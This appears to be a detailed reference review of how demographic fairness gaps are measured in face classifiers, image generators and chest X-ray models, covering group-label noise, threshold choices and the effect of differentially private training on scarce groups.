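Some label errors are deliberate. Lamy and colleagues show that a data holder can make the group label differentially private by flipping it at random with a probability of at least 1/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1 that is about 27%, which would leave 46% of any gap between two groups of equal size. An auditor who knows the flipping rate can divide the measured gap by 0.46 to recover the true gap, but this also magnifies the statistical uncertainty.

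When the wrong labels are ordinary mistakes, the error rates are unknown, so someone has to relabel a sample to estimate them. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) suggests also using the formula to choose between several imperfect sets of group labels. Mixing two groups multiplies the distance between their average pictures by 1 − p − q, so the set of labels with the largest distance is the least contaminated.

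The formula doesn't hold exactly for the AUC, which compares pairs of cases. A contaminated group contains pairs in which the sick patient truly belongs to one group and the healthy patient to the other, and neither group's own AUC covers those pairs.

### When the mistakes aren't random

The derivation assumed that mislabelled people are typical of their group. This can easily fail. A dark or blurred photograph makes it harder for an annotator to judge someone's race and harder for a model to judge whether they are smiling. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and annotators put 100 hard pictures from B into A. The model is right about only 30 of those:

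| | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really A | 1,000 | 900 | 90.0% |
| Really B | 1,000 | 850 | 85.0% |
| Labelled A | 1,100 | 930 | 84.5% |
| Labelled B | 900 | 820 | 91.1% |

The formula predicts a measured gap of about 4.5 points in A's favor. The auditor would find a gap of 6.6 points in B's favor, and might then adjust the model to help the wrong group.

The formula also fails when there is a third group. If a model is 90% accurate for both A and B but 70% accurate for C, and 20% of the people labelled B belong to C, then the measured accuracy for B will be 86%, and the audit will show a four-point gap between A and B that doesn't exist. This could happen with FairFace's seven categories, since people confuse Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another.

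### Target labels that are worse for one group

Wrong target labels can create a measured gap even when the model is equally accurate for every group. If a model is right with probability *a* and the test label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the model, its prediction matches the label with probability a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Suppose the model is 90% accurate for everyone, but the labels are wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. It will score 86% on the younger patients and 74% on the older ones, a 12-point gap that comes entirely from the labels.

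Noise like this also distorts comparisons between private and non-private models. Suppose private training lowers true accuracy from 90% to 80% in both age groups. Measured accuracy falls from 86% to 77% for the young and from 74% to 68% for the old, so the gap appears to narrow from 12 points to 9. An auditor could conclude that private training helped older patients, when it harmed both groups equally. Because the "No Finding" labels are worst for patients over 80, a result like this on chest X-rays needs checking against better labels.

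Label errors can also hide a real gap, as when a model learns to miss the same patients that the radiologists missed. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if a developer adjusts a model until its error rates on noisy labels are equal across groups, its true error rates are also equal, provided the noise is the same in every group. If the noise differs between groups, the true error rates can still differ.

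### FairFace as a labelling tool

Many face datasets have no race labels, and AI-generated faces don't belong to real people who could report their race. Researchers therefore often use predictions from a classifier trained on FairFace as group labels. The program finds and crops the face, then predicts race, gender and age band.

Wei and colleagues used the classifier to label 56,000 faces from eight image generators, 1,000 for each combination of generator and prompt. The prompts asked for a portrait of a person, either with no emotion or with one of six, such as happy or fearful. On photographs of real people, the classifier got gender right 97% of the time, race 90% and age band 73%. Because it did badly on Indian and Latino faces, they merged those groups with Middle Eastern faces into "Others", so their audit can't show whether a generator leaves out Latino people.

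Young Black women made up an average of 1.3% of the faces generated from the neutral prompt, compared with the 5.3% expected from world population figures, and four of the generators produced none.

Classifier errors could explain a result like that only if the classifier missed about three-quarters of young Black women, enough to turn a true share of 5.3% into a measured 1.3%. When a group is almost absent, errors mostly add members, so they would tend to hide a shortage. If a group's true share is *s*, and the classifier recognizes a share *t* of its members and wrongly adds a share *f* of everyone else, the measured share is s·t + (1 − s)·f. With s = 1%, t = 95% and f = 1%, the measured share is 1.9%, nearly double the true share.

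For larger groups, the way a classifier's errors are split between groups matters more than its average accuracy, as *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) points out. Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of images of men and women. A classifier that is right about 94% of each will label half the images as women. One that is right about 98% of women and 90% of men has the same average accuracy but will label 54% as women. An auditor who knows both accuracy rates can calculate the true share from the measured one.

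Those rates can change with the content of the picture. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025) describes a test in which three gender classifiers labelled 13,200 faces generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts combined a gender, a race and a trait such as "attractive" or "unhappy". *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) gives results for this generator and for version 3.5. On version 2.1 faces without a prompted trait, the FairFace classifier was right about 96.8% of women and 98.9% of men, while DeepFace was right about 51.1% of women and 99.6% of men. InsightFace recognized only 1% of the "unhappy" Black women from version 3.5 as women, so anyone relying on it would conclude that the generator almost always draws men when asked for unhappy Black women.

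FairFace was much steadier, at 88.7% or better for women with negative traits, but its errors still depend somewhat on the prompt, which is a problem for audits that compare prompts. Wei and colleagues checked for this and found that the classifier recognized at least 97% of each gender under all six emotions.

To test a classifier on AI-generated faces, researchers usually treat the group named in the prompt as the correct label. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) did this with 1,832 faces and found that FairFace was right about race 95% to 96% of the time and about gender more than 99%. On the seven race groups in its own photographs, FairFace is right only 72% of the time. The test was easier because it used only four races and dropped Latino and Middle Eastern answers, which removes the hardest cases. A generator asked for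 "an Asian woman" may also draw a stereotype, the kind of face that classifiers agree on most. The high race score therefore probably doesn't apply to ordinary photographs. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) makes the more basic objection that nobody can verify the demographic group of a generated face.

Some audits use FairFace's pictures and labels directly. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had four models that match pictures to text pick the 100 FairFace pictures closest to phrases such as "Photo of a surgeon", and counted the labels. On average, 68% of the pictures picked for "surgeon" were labelled male and 33% were labelled Indian. They treat any departure from an even split as bias, including across three age bands. But people aged 20 to 39 alone make up 52% of FairFace's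 training pictures, so a model that picked at random would look biased towards adults.

The classifiers can also become part of the training. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) rewards a generator when CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, detects a wider range of groups in its output. A generator trained this way could learn to exploit CLIP's mistakes instead of drawing more varied people. To check for this, the researchers also score the results with the FairFace classifier and a third model, and the three agree more often after training than before. This makes simple exploitation of CLIP's mistakes less likely, although all three models could share the same stereotypes. The researchers test CLIP itself on labelled FairFace pictures, so its accuracy is again measured against the votes of FairFace's crowd workers.

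## Gaps found in models trained without privacy protection

Models trained without clipping or noise already work better for some groups than for others. These gaps are the baseline for judging private training.

### Gender classifiers trained on four face datasets

Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-34, separately on FairFace, UTKFace, CelebA and LFWA+, a collection of about 13,000 newspaper faces. They then had each model predict the gender of faces from three other sources: 5,000 from tweets sent from France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela; 8,000 from press photographs; and 8,000 from a collection of protest pictures. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the three sources.

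| Training data | Everyone | Women | Men | Men minus women | White | Not White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 95.0% | 95.9% | +0.9 points | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| UTKFace | 90.4% | 84.3% | 93.1% | +8.8 points | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| CelebA | 87.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | −11.8 points | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| LFWA+ | 83.8% | 62.0% | 94.3% | +32.3 points | 85.0% | 81.5% |

In Kärkkäinen and Joo's results, the CelebA model favored women. They acknowledge this in one passage but write in another that every model except FairFace's favored men.

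The gaps have been attributed to unbalanced training data, and CelebA contains more women than men. But UTKFace is 52% male, and the model trained on it was still almost nine points worse on women, so gender balance can't be the whole explanation. Age may also contribute, because the women in UTKFace tend to be younger than the men, and a model could learn to associate older faces with men.

In this task the group label is also the target label, so a model biased toward predicting "male" gains accuracy on men and loses it on women. The UTKFace and CelebA models have nearly the same average of the two accuracies (88.7% and 88.8%) but are biased in opposite directions. Much of the gap between men and women therefore comes from each model's decision threshold, and less from how well it distinguishes men's faces from women's.

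The gaps are larger when people are grouped by both race and gender. The UTKFace model was right about 95% of Middle Eastern men and 73% of Middle Eastern women. The CelebA model was right about 94% of East Asian women and 65% of East Asian men. The LFWA+ model was right about 43% of Black women, which is worse than chance. Even the FairFace model, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point between men and women, ranged from 87% for East Asian men to 99% for Middle Eastern men.

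The size of the dataset doesn't explain FairFace's advantage. A model trained on only 9,000 FairFace pictures reached 92.6%, beating the one trained on CelebA's 200,000. The comparison somewhat favors FairFace, though, because Mechanical Turk workers labelled both its faces and the test faces, and its Flickr pictures probably look more like pictures from tweets than celebrity portraits do.

A model can also be much more accurate on the dataset it was trained on than on others. The CelebA model correctly classified 97% of CelebA's faces, but only about 81% of FairFace's White faces and 78% of the others. An experiment that trains and tests on CelebA, with or without privacy, may therefore poorly reflect the accuracy gaps in everyday photographs.

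### Commercial services and newer models

In August 2019, Kärkkäinen and Joo used 7,476 FairFace pictures to test gender classifiers sold by Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. IBM's service was right about 93% of Black men and 76% of Black women. Face++ was right about 97% of Indian men and 77% of Indian women. Amazon's gaps were smaller, at most about eight points.

Microsoft's software failed to find some faces, including those of about a quarter of the Black men, and its results depend on whether an auditor counts these failures as errors. If they are counted, the software was more accurate for women than for men in six of the seven race groups. If they are left out, it was more accurate for men in six of the seven.

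These services have surely changed since 2019, and many researchers now test vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The direction of the gap still varies. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses FairFace to compare autoregressive models, which write an answer piece by piece, with diffusion models, which refine the whole answer in several passes. On pictures cropped tightly around the face, the gender gap ran in opposite directions in the two types of model. The autoregressive models also matched FairFace's race labels more accurately, and including more of the surroundings changed their gender accuracy by less than 4%.

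Training data alone doesn't determine the direction of a model's bias. Siddiqui and colleagues had models pick FairFace pictures to match job titles. For "dermatologist", 78% of the faces one version of CLIP picked were male, against 24% for another, although OpenAI trained both versions on the same 400 million captioned pictures. This test measures which faces a model associates with a job, not the model's accuracy.

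*FairLens* (2026) asks models 69 questions about hiring, legal matters and health care, using 1,505 UTKFace pictures of adults aged 25 to 65. Its "senior" group covers only people aged 60 to 65, so the results would not show whether a model treats 80-year-olds badly.

A model can have small demographic gaps because it performs poorly for everyone. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can tell if two photographs show the same person, using two face collections that are not among the four in this reference. On one collection, Ovis1.5 had the smallest gap between ethnic groups, but it was wrong about 49% of the time, which is close to guessing. On the other, FaceLLM-8B was the most accurate model and also had the smallest gender gap, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less fairness.

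### The first chest X-ray audits

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 findings in three public X-ray collections: CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For each finding, they compared patient groups by true positive rate, the share of patients with the finding whom the model identifies. A gap in this rate between groups violates equal opportunity.

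On CheXpert, the average gap between men and women was 6.2 percentage points, ranging from zero for edema to 13.9 for consolidation. The average gap between the best and worst age groups was 27 points. Race could be studied only in MIMIC-CXR, where the average gap between the best and worst groups was 22.6 points and Hispanic patients most often did worse than the typical group.

These figures aren't directly comparable. There are two sexes but five age groups and six race groups, and the gap between the best and worst groups tends to grow with the number of groups, even when all the differences are due to chance. A model trained on all three collections had the smallest sex and age gaps, but it covered only the eight labels that the collections share, so its test was different and possibly easier.

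*CheXclusion* also tests whether a model detects a disease more often in groups that make up more of the patients with it. Most of the correlations were positive, but only 6 of 33 were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that adding more patients from a group might not close its gap. That is a reasonable warning, but each correlation used 14 labels or fewer and the significance test was strict, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of group size.

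In the same group's 2021 study, the underdiagnosis rate on CheXpert was highest for women and for patients aged 20 to 40. On MIMIC-CXR it was also high for Black and Hispanic patients and for those on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes. Groups that combined two of these traits often had even higher rates. In the NIH collection, men had a higher rate than women.

In groups where sick patients were more often labelled healthy, healthy patients were less often labelled sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same inverse relationship in a newer model.

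The ranking reverses when the measure is the share of patients labelled healthy by the model who were actually sick. This share was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones. A young woman's "healthy" result was therefore more likely to be correct, even though the model was more likely to miss her disease if she had one. This is possible because fewer young patients are sick.

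### Equal AUC, unequal errors

The inverse pattern would also appear if a model ranked patients equally well in every group but gave one group lower scores. Suppose a model scores patients from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, and the hospital follows up on any score of 50 or more. Groups A and B each have five healthy and five sick patients, and every score in B is 20 points below the matching score in A.

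| | Scores of healthy patients | Scores of sick patients | AUC | Healthy patients flagged | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 0.96 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Group B | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 0.96 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The two groups have the same AUC because it depends only on how each group's sick patients rank against its own healthy ones. In both groups, the sick patient has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. Both groups also have an accuracy of 8 out of 10. But the model misses 40% of the sick patients in group B and none in group A.

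A hospital could fix this without retraining the model by using a threshold of 30 for group B, which would make the results for the two groups identical. A threshold of 30 for everyone would also catch every sick patient, but it would flag four of the five healthy people in group A.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether real models behave like this. They used nine public encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and fitted a simple classifier on each encoder for each of 13 findings, giving 117 models. Each model had one threshold for all patients, chosen to catch 80% of the positive validation images. The table gives the median gap between the race groups with the highest and lowest values, with the gap expected by chance in brackets.

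| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| AUC gap | 0.034 (0.033) | 0.060 (0.046) |
| Models with a significant AUC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 5.9 points (2.9) | 11.8 points (3.8) |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 54 of 117 | 107 of 117 |

In CheXpert, the Black group had the lowest false positive rate in 68 of the models and the lowest true positive rate in 69. These patterns would both result if the models gave Black patients lower scores. In MIMIC-CXR, the models typically detected a finding in 70% of White patients under 40 who had it, but in 50% of Hispanic patients of the same age.

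The race gap in the true positive rate wasn't statistically significant for any model in either hospital. The evidence is firm for unequal false alarms, but only suggestive that the models miss more sick patients in some race groups.

The finding that the AUCs don't differ is also limited by CheXpert's test set, which had only 515 Black patients. To see what size of gap their test could detect, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels and added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test detected the resulting drop in AUC only 25% of the time when the noise was half as large as the normal spread of scores, and 64% of the time when it was as large as the full spread. The study could therefore have missed a model being moderately worse at reading Black patients' X-rays.

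Two of their results cast doubt on other audits. When they pooled all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant AUC gap by race, although none did within either hospital. Most of the Black test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian ones from CheXpert, so a comparison by race was partly a comparison between hospitals. When they assigned race at random and treated each image as independent, about half of the tests for a gap in the false positive rate came out as significant, against the expected 5%. Resampling whole patients brought this down to 5%.

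*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) also found larger differences in error rates than in AUC. The study divided 34,809 CheXpert test images into eight groups by age, sex and whether the patient was White. Ordinary training produced an equalized-odds gap of 15.4 points and an AUC gap of 6.0 points.

The models' ranking ability also differs by age. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant AUC gaps between age groups in 64 of the 117 models. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports much larger gaps for a single network on CheXpert, with an AUC of 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64, 0.746 for older patients and 0.597 for younger ones. The paper attributes these gaps to underrepresentation, but patients aged 65 and over account for about 44% of CheXpert's images. A better explanation may be that some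 age groups are harder to diagnose, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider likely.

*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) also found age gaps on CheXpert. Even the models with the fewest significant gaps had them in six of nine comparisons. DINOv2, an encoder trained on general images, had no significant gap between men and women, but it had the lowest median score.

### Differences in disease rates

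Part of a gap in error rates can arise because a disease is more common in some groups than in others. Suppose a certain shadow on the lung is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. In a group where 10% of patients are sick, a patient with this shadow has a 25% chance of being sick. In a group where 30% are sick, the chance is 56%. A model that can tell the groups apart, for example from signs of age in the image, would correctly give the same shadow a higher score in the second group. With a threshold of 50%, it would flag patients with the shadow only in the second group, which would then have more false alarms and fewer missed diagnoses.

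According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Bernhardt and colleagues made a similar objection to the underdiagnosis study, arguing that differences in disease rates and label quality make its results hard to interpret. When Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets to even out ages and disease rates, the gap in error rates between race groups shrank but did not disappear. Lotfinia and colleagues found that 88 of 117 models still had a significant race gap in the false positive rate among patients from the same hospital and age band with the same X-ray view.

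The recorded disease rates may also be wrong, since they will be too low for any group that doctors underdiagnose.

Disease rates matter even more for another common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the finding, and recall is the share of patients with the finding whom the model flags. Mottez and colleagues used this measure to audit a network trained on CheXpert. Averaged over four findings, the gap was 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. They conclude that the model's performance is especially unequal by race.

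A model that guesses at random has an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of patients with the finding, so its area differs between groups whenever their disease rates do. At the disease rates Mottez and colleagues report, random guessing would produce average gaps of about 0.5 points by sex, 6.1 by age and 5.5 by race. This effect shrinks as a model improves and disappears for a perfect one, so the race gap of 8.7 points probably isn't all due to disease rates. But it is risky to conclude from the reported gaps that race matters five times as much as sex. The race gap is also the largest difference among three groups, one of which, Black patients, supplies only 7% of the images.

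The race gap in missed diagnoses was much smaller. For pleural effusion in women, the network missed 15.9% of cases among White patients, 15.4% among Black patients and 13.6% among Asian patients. These figures cover only one finding and one threshold. The researchers chose that threshold to catch over 95% of cases, but it caught far fewer.

The AUC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on how common a disease is, which is why *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) relies on it. It still depends on how sick the patients are, because advanced disease is easier to detect. Small groups are a problem with any measure. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found fairly small gaps by sex and race in MIMIC-CXR, except for Asian patients, who make up only about 4% of that dataset and whose results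 were often much better or much worse than everyone else's.

### Should each group have its own threshold?

If the problem is a shared threshold, the obvious solution is to give each group its own. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to this for several reasons:

- Small groups provide too few patients to set a threshold accurately.
- The number of thresholds multiplies with every attribute. Two sexes, five age bands and six race groups would already need 60.
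- Race has unclear boundaries, and the same person may report it differently at different times.
- A threshold for each group can equalize both kinds of error only where the groups' performance curves cross. Otherwise, the hospital would have to make the model deliberately worse for some patients.

These are serious problems for thresholds based on race, but a threshold can instead depend on a technical factor. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by Lotter that set a separate threshold for each X-ray view (the direction in which the beam passed through the chest). This reduced the underdiagnosis gap between race groups without using patients' race.

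Lower thresholds also create more work, because somebody has to check the additional findings a model flags. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, kept a model's scores unchanged on MIMIC-CXR and lowered only the thresholds for rare findings. The share of rare findings the model missed fell from 87% to 74%, and the miss rate for the worst-off race group fell from 95% to 88%. But the number of rare findings it flagged rose from about 6 to 19 per hundred studies. Lotfinia and colleagues didn't test any method of changing thresholds.

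A study of private training that reports only AUC could also miss such a change. If noise and clipping lowered one group's scores without changing their order, the model would miss more sick people in that group at the same threshold, but the AUC gap would stay the same.

### Can a model see race in an X-ray?

Networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and nobody has fully explained how. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) ruled out some simple explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the networks still reached 0.92 to 0.99 when all the patients had a similar index. In mammograms, breast density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images. The patients' diagnoses were also much worse predictors than the X-rays.

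Race information in a disease model matters for diagnosis if the model uses it as a shortcut, for example by giving Black patients lower scores for pleural effusion because fewer of them had it in the training data. Gichoya and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. It succeeded, and they concluded that disease models risk using race in their decisions. Mottez and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a CheXpert network and could predict sex with an AUC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found demographic information in models for X-rays, eye scans and skin images, and linked it to the gaps between groups.

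Glocker and colleagues reply that a network can contain information about race without using it to diagnose. Suppose a network's last layer receives two numbers, x and y, and computes its disease score as x + y. In one race group, x is one point higher on average and y is one point lower. A new layer that computes x − y could identify the group quite well, but the average disease score would be the same for both groups. The test with a new last layer can't rule this out, because it replaces the part of the network that determines which information affects the diagnosis.

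Mottez and colleagues offer some evidence that race affects the diagnosis. Of the five features that most influenced their network's predictions of cardiomegaly, two pushed the prediction in opposite directions in different race groups. This might mean that the network treats the groups differently, but the groups also differ in age and disease rates, which could have the same effect.

Other results suggest that what a network learns about race isn't the main cause of the gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each race category and left another untrained, with random settings. The median race gap in the false positive rate was about nine or ten percentage points in every case. The final classifier still learned from the ordinary training data, so it could have picked up a connection between race and disease from the encoder's output.

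Sun and colleagues also trained a network to keep demographic information out of its disease features, which cut the equalized-odds gap from 15.4 to 10.9 points. However, a separate classifier still correctly predicted from those features whether a patient was White 59% of the time, down from 62%, so the amount of racial information in a model seems to be a poor guide to the size of its gaps.

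## Face experiments that make one group scarce and then train privately

Some researchers make one group rare in a training set to test whether clipping and noise add to the gaps that ordinary training produces. They train one model on that set with DP-SGD and another without, then compare how much accuracy each group loses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this with darker-skinned faces in 2019, and a second team did it with men in CelebA in 2020.

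### Five hundred darker faces among 30,000

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took most of their pictures from Diversity in Faces (DiF), a collection of Flickr photographs that IBM had just released. They sampled 29,500 lighter-skinned faces with a very high ITA, the skin-tone score computed from an image's colors. They then added 500 darker-skinned faces from UTKFace, split evenly between men and women, for a ratio of 59 lighter faces to each darker one.

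Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cropped each picture to the face plus a 40% margin and shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels. They trained ResNet-18, an 11-million-parameter network pretrained on ImageNet, to predict gender. The private runs made 60 passes over the data in batches of 256, with a clipping bound of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. An average batch held about four darker faces. According to their chart's legend, they tested two privacy levels, ε = 5.69 and ε = 9.16.

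Accuracy fell more on the darker faces than on the lighter ones, so private training widened the gap. It is hard to tell by how much, because the results for faces appear only as bars on an axis marked every 20 points, and the text gives no figures. A reviewer of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's paper complained that it kept using phrases such as "drops (much) more" without detail. The exact numbers in the paper are for handwritten digits, where the gap grew sharply, and there is no reason to expect faces to behave the same way.

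The abstract describes the result as a gap between Black and White faces, but the lighter group was chosen by skin tone. UTKFace labels race, not skin tone, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't explain how they picked its darker faces. They may have used the "Black" label.

### Skin color or image source?

Every lighter face in the experiment came from one dataset and every darker face from the other:

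| | DiF | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 29,500 | 0 |
| Darker skin | 0 | 500 |

Because two of the four cells are empty, nobody can separate the effect of skin color from the effect of where the pictures came from. UTKFace mixes two older face collections with pictures from web searches, so its faces could differ from Flickr faces in lighting, sharpness, pose and age. Cropping all the pictures the same way removes only some of these differences.

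Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mixed the sources because DiF labelled some lighter-skinned people as dark-skinned, as they explain in their reply to the reviewers, *Author Response for Submission 8969*. Taking the darker faces from DiF would have put some of these people in the scarce group, and with only 500 pictures a few dozen errors would matter.

Both models used the same pictures, so a difference between the sources can't by itself explain why the private model did worse than the ordinary one on the UTKFace pictures. The experiment shows that private training can reduce accuracy more for a small group whose pictures look unlike the rest, but not that skin color made them look different. Adding 500 lighter-skinned UTKFace faces would have helped separate the effect of skin color from that of the source. If the private model had lost as much accuracy on those as on the darker-skinned ones,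 the source would be the more likely cause.

The lighter group may be unusual too. ITA is the arctangent of (L − 50)/b, where L is the skin's lightness and b its yellowness, and the usual scale calls skin "very light" from 55 degrees. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov required more than 80. If DiF's scores are the standard angle, a face of lightness 75 would need a yellowness below about 4.4 to pass 80, which is very little for human skin. Black-and-white photographs have no yellowness, and bluish light reduces it. So many pictures in the majority group may be grey or cold-looking, which the UTKFace pictures don't have to be.

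The design rightly balances gender in the scarce group. Half the UTKFace faces are men, so a model that learned to recognize which dataset a face came from couldn't use that to guess the person's gender.

### Eighty-three test faces

The test set had 5,000 pictures in the same proportions as the training set, so only about 83 showed darker faces. Each of these changes that group's accuracy by 1.2 points. If the model is right about 80% of them, the standard error is about 4.4 points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 71% to 89%. For the roughly 4,917 lighter faces, at 95% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 points.

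The change in accuracy from the ordinary model to the private one is a bit easier to measure, because both models are tested on the same faces. Suppose the private model gets 12 faces wrong that the ordinary model got right, and 2 right that the ordinary model got wrong. Accuracy has dropped by 10 faces, or 12 points, with a standard error of 4.3, so the real drop is probably between 4 and 20 points. That would be good evidence of a drop, though its size would remain uncertain. A drop of 5 points, or about four faces, could be luck.

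These calculations cover only the choice of test faces. Training the same private model again with new random noise, or drawing a different 500 faces, would also change the results somewhat. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't describe any repeated runs for faces, although one reviewer asked how hard it would be to put error bounds on the bars. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025), which tried to reproduce 11 recent methods for private training, lists the extra randomness from the noise as a difficulty specific to this field. Some of the 11 methods held up, while others did worse outside the conditions of their original experiments.

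Keeping the training proportions in the test set also makes the harm hard to see in overall accuracy. If accuracy on the darker faces fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by only a third of a point. A test set with equal numbers of darker and lighter faces would have made the drop visible in overall accuracy and measured it much more precisely.

The reviewers also objected to the ratio. One pointed out that 60 to 1 doesn't match the American population, where the ratio is below 10 to 1, or, apparently, the world's. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replied that they chose it to measure the effect of DP-SGD on an underrepresented group, not to reflect any country or real dataset. That is a fair answer, but it means the result can't be used to predict what private training would do to a typical collection of faces.

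### Seventy-two groups by age, gender and skin color

In their second face experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov drew 60,000 DiF pictures at random instead of setting the group sizes themselves. They trained models to predict age and measured accuracy in 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin color. The private model tended to be less accurate than the ordinary one on the smaller groups. Accuracy fell most in the groups where the ordinary model was already weak, an effect they call "the poor get poorer".

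This test avoids the problem of mixed sources, but its skin-color groups rely on the DiF labels that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered too unreliable for the gender test. Random errors in those labels would shrink the measured differences by skin color.

Age is also both the target label and part of the definition of the group. Clipping and noise may push a model toward the most common answers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw this in another experiment, where a private language model strongly favored the most popular words. An age classifier that did the same would guess "20s" or "30s" more often and lose accuracy on 80-year-olds, whatever their skin color or gender. Groups of old people would then be small, have low accuracy and lose much of it under private training because their age label is rare. That is a different finding from private training failing on people who look unlike the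 majority.

It is unclear whether the pattern is real. One reviewer saw "no clear trend" in the chart of accuracy against group size, and another wrote that the two charts of the 72 groups show very little without a trend line or some statistics. An even split would give each group about 830 of the 60,000 pictures, but many groups must be far smaller, so their accuracy will vary a lot from one model to the next.

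Chance alone wouldn't produce the "poor get poorer" pattern, though, because a group that scored badly with the ordinary model partly through bad luck should tend to score better with a second model.

### Making men scarce in CelebA

Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) tested milder imbalances and a wider range of privacy levels in *Neither Private Nor Fair*. They trained ResNet-18, again pretrained on ImageNet, to detect smiles in 30,000 CelebA pictures. Half the pictures in every version of the training set showed a smile. The number of men varied between versions, at 9,000, 6,000, 3,000, 300 or 30, and the rest were women.

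This design is cleaner than the gender test. All the pictures come from one dataset, the total stays at 30,000, and the group label, "Male", is among CelebA's most reliable. It also uses five group sizes, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used one. However, the target label, "Smiling", is less reliable than "Male".

Farrand and colleagues used three noise levels, which gave ε = 1.15, 4.98 and 16.2 at δ = 10⁻⁶. For the training set with 3,000 men, they report overall accuracy:

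| Privacy level | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 91.65% | |
| ε = 16.2 | 87.51% | 4.1 points |
| ε = 4.98 | 85.61% | 6.0 points |
| ε = 1.15 | 71.05% | 20.6 points |

Guessing would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces, so the strictest model's advantage over guessing was only about half the ordinary model's.

Part of this loss may come from the batch size. Farrand and colleagues used batches of 32 and a clipping bound of 5, so the clipped gradients in one step could add up to a length of at most 160. At ε = 4.98, the noise across the model's 11 million parameters had a length of about 11,600, which is 73 times that maximum. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's gender test at ε = 5.69, the noise was only 13 times as long as the largest possible sum. Farrand and colleagues took eight times as many steps, which averages out some, but not all,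 of the extra noise. Demelius and colleagues have studied whether better settings also reduce the gaps.

### The gap at each level of scarcity

The accuracy gap here is women's accuracy minus men's. Farrand and colleagues give figures for the two ends of the range and show the rest in a chart:

| Men in the training set | Gap at ε = 16.2 | Gap at ε = 4.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (30%) | 5.1 points | 5.2 points |
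| 6,000, 3,000 or 300 (20%, 10%, 1%) | little change | little change |
| 30 (0.1%) | 19 points | 52 points |

The paper reports the 5.1 and 5.2 as "more disparity", which could mean the gap itself or its increase over the non-private model. The rest of the paper fits the first reading better. If so, some of the gap was probably there without privacy, so it grew by less than five points.

The 52-point gap is very odd. Women's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so men's accuracy was at most 48%, which is worse than chance if smiling and unsmiling men are equally common in the test. It was probably well below 48%, because a private model at this level also misclassifies some women. The model trained on nearly 30,000 pictures of women, and a smile on a man looks a lot like a smile on a woman, so it is hard to see how a smile detector that works on women could do worse than chance on men.

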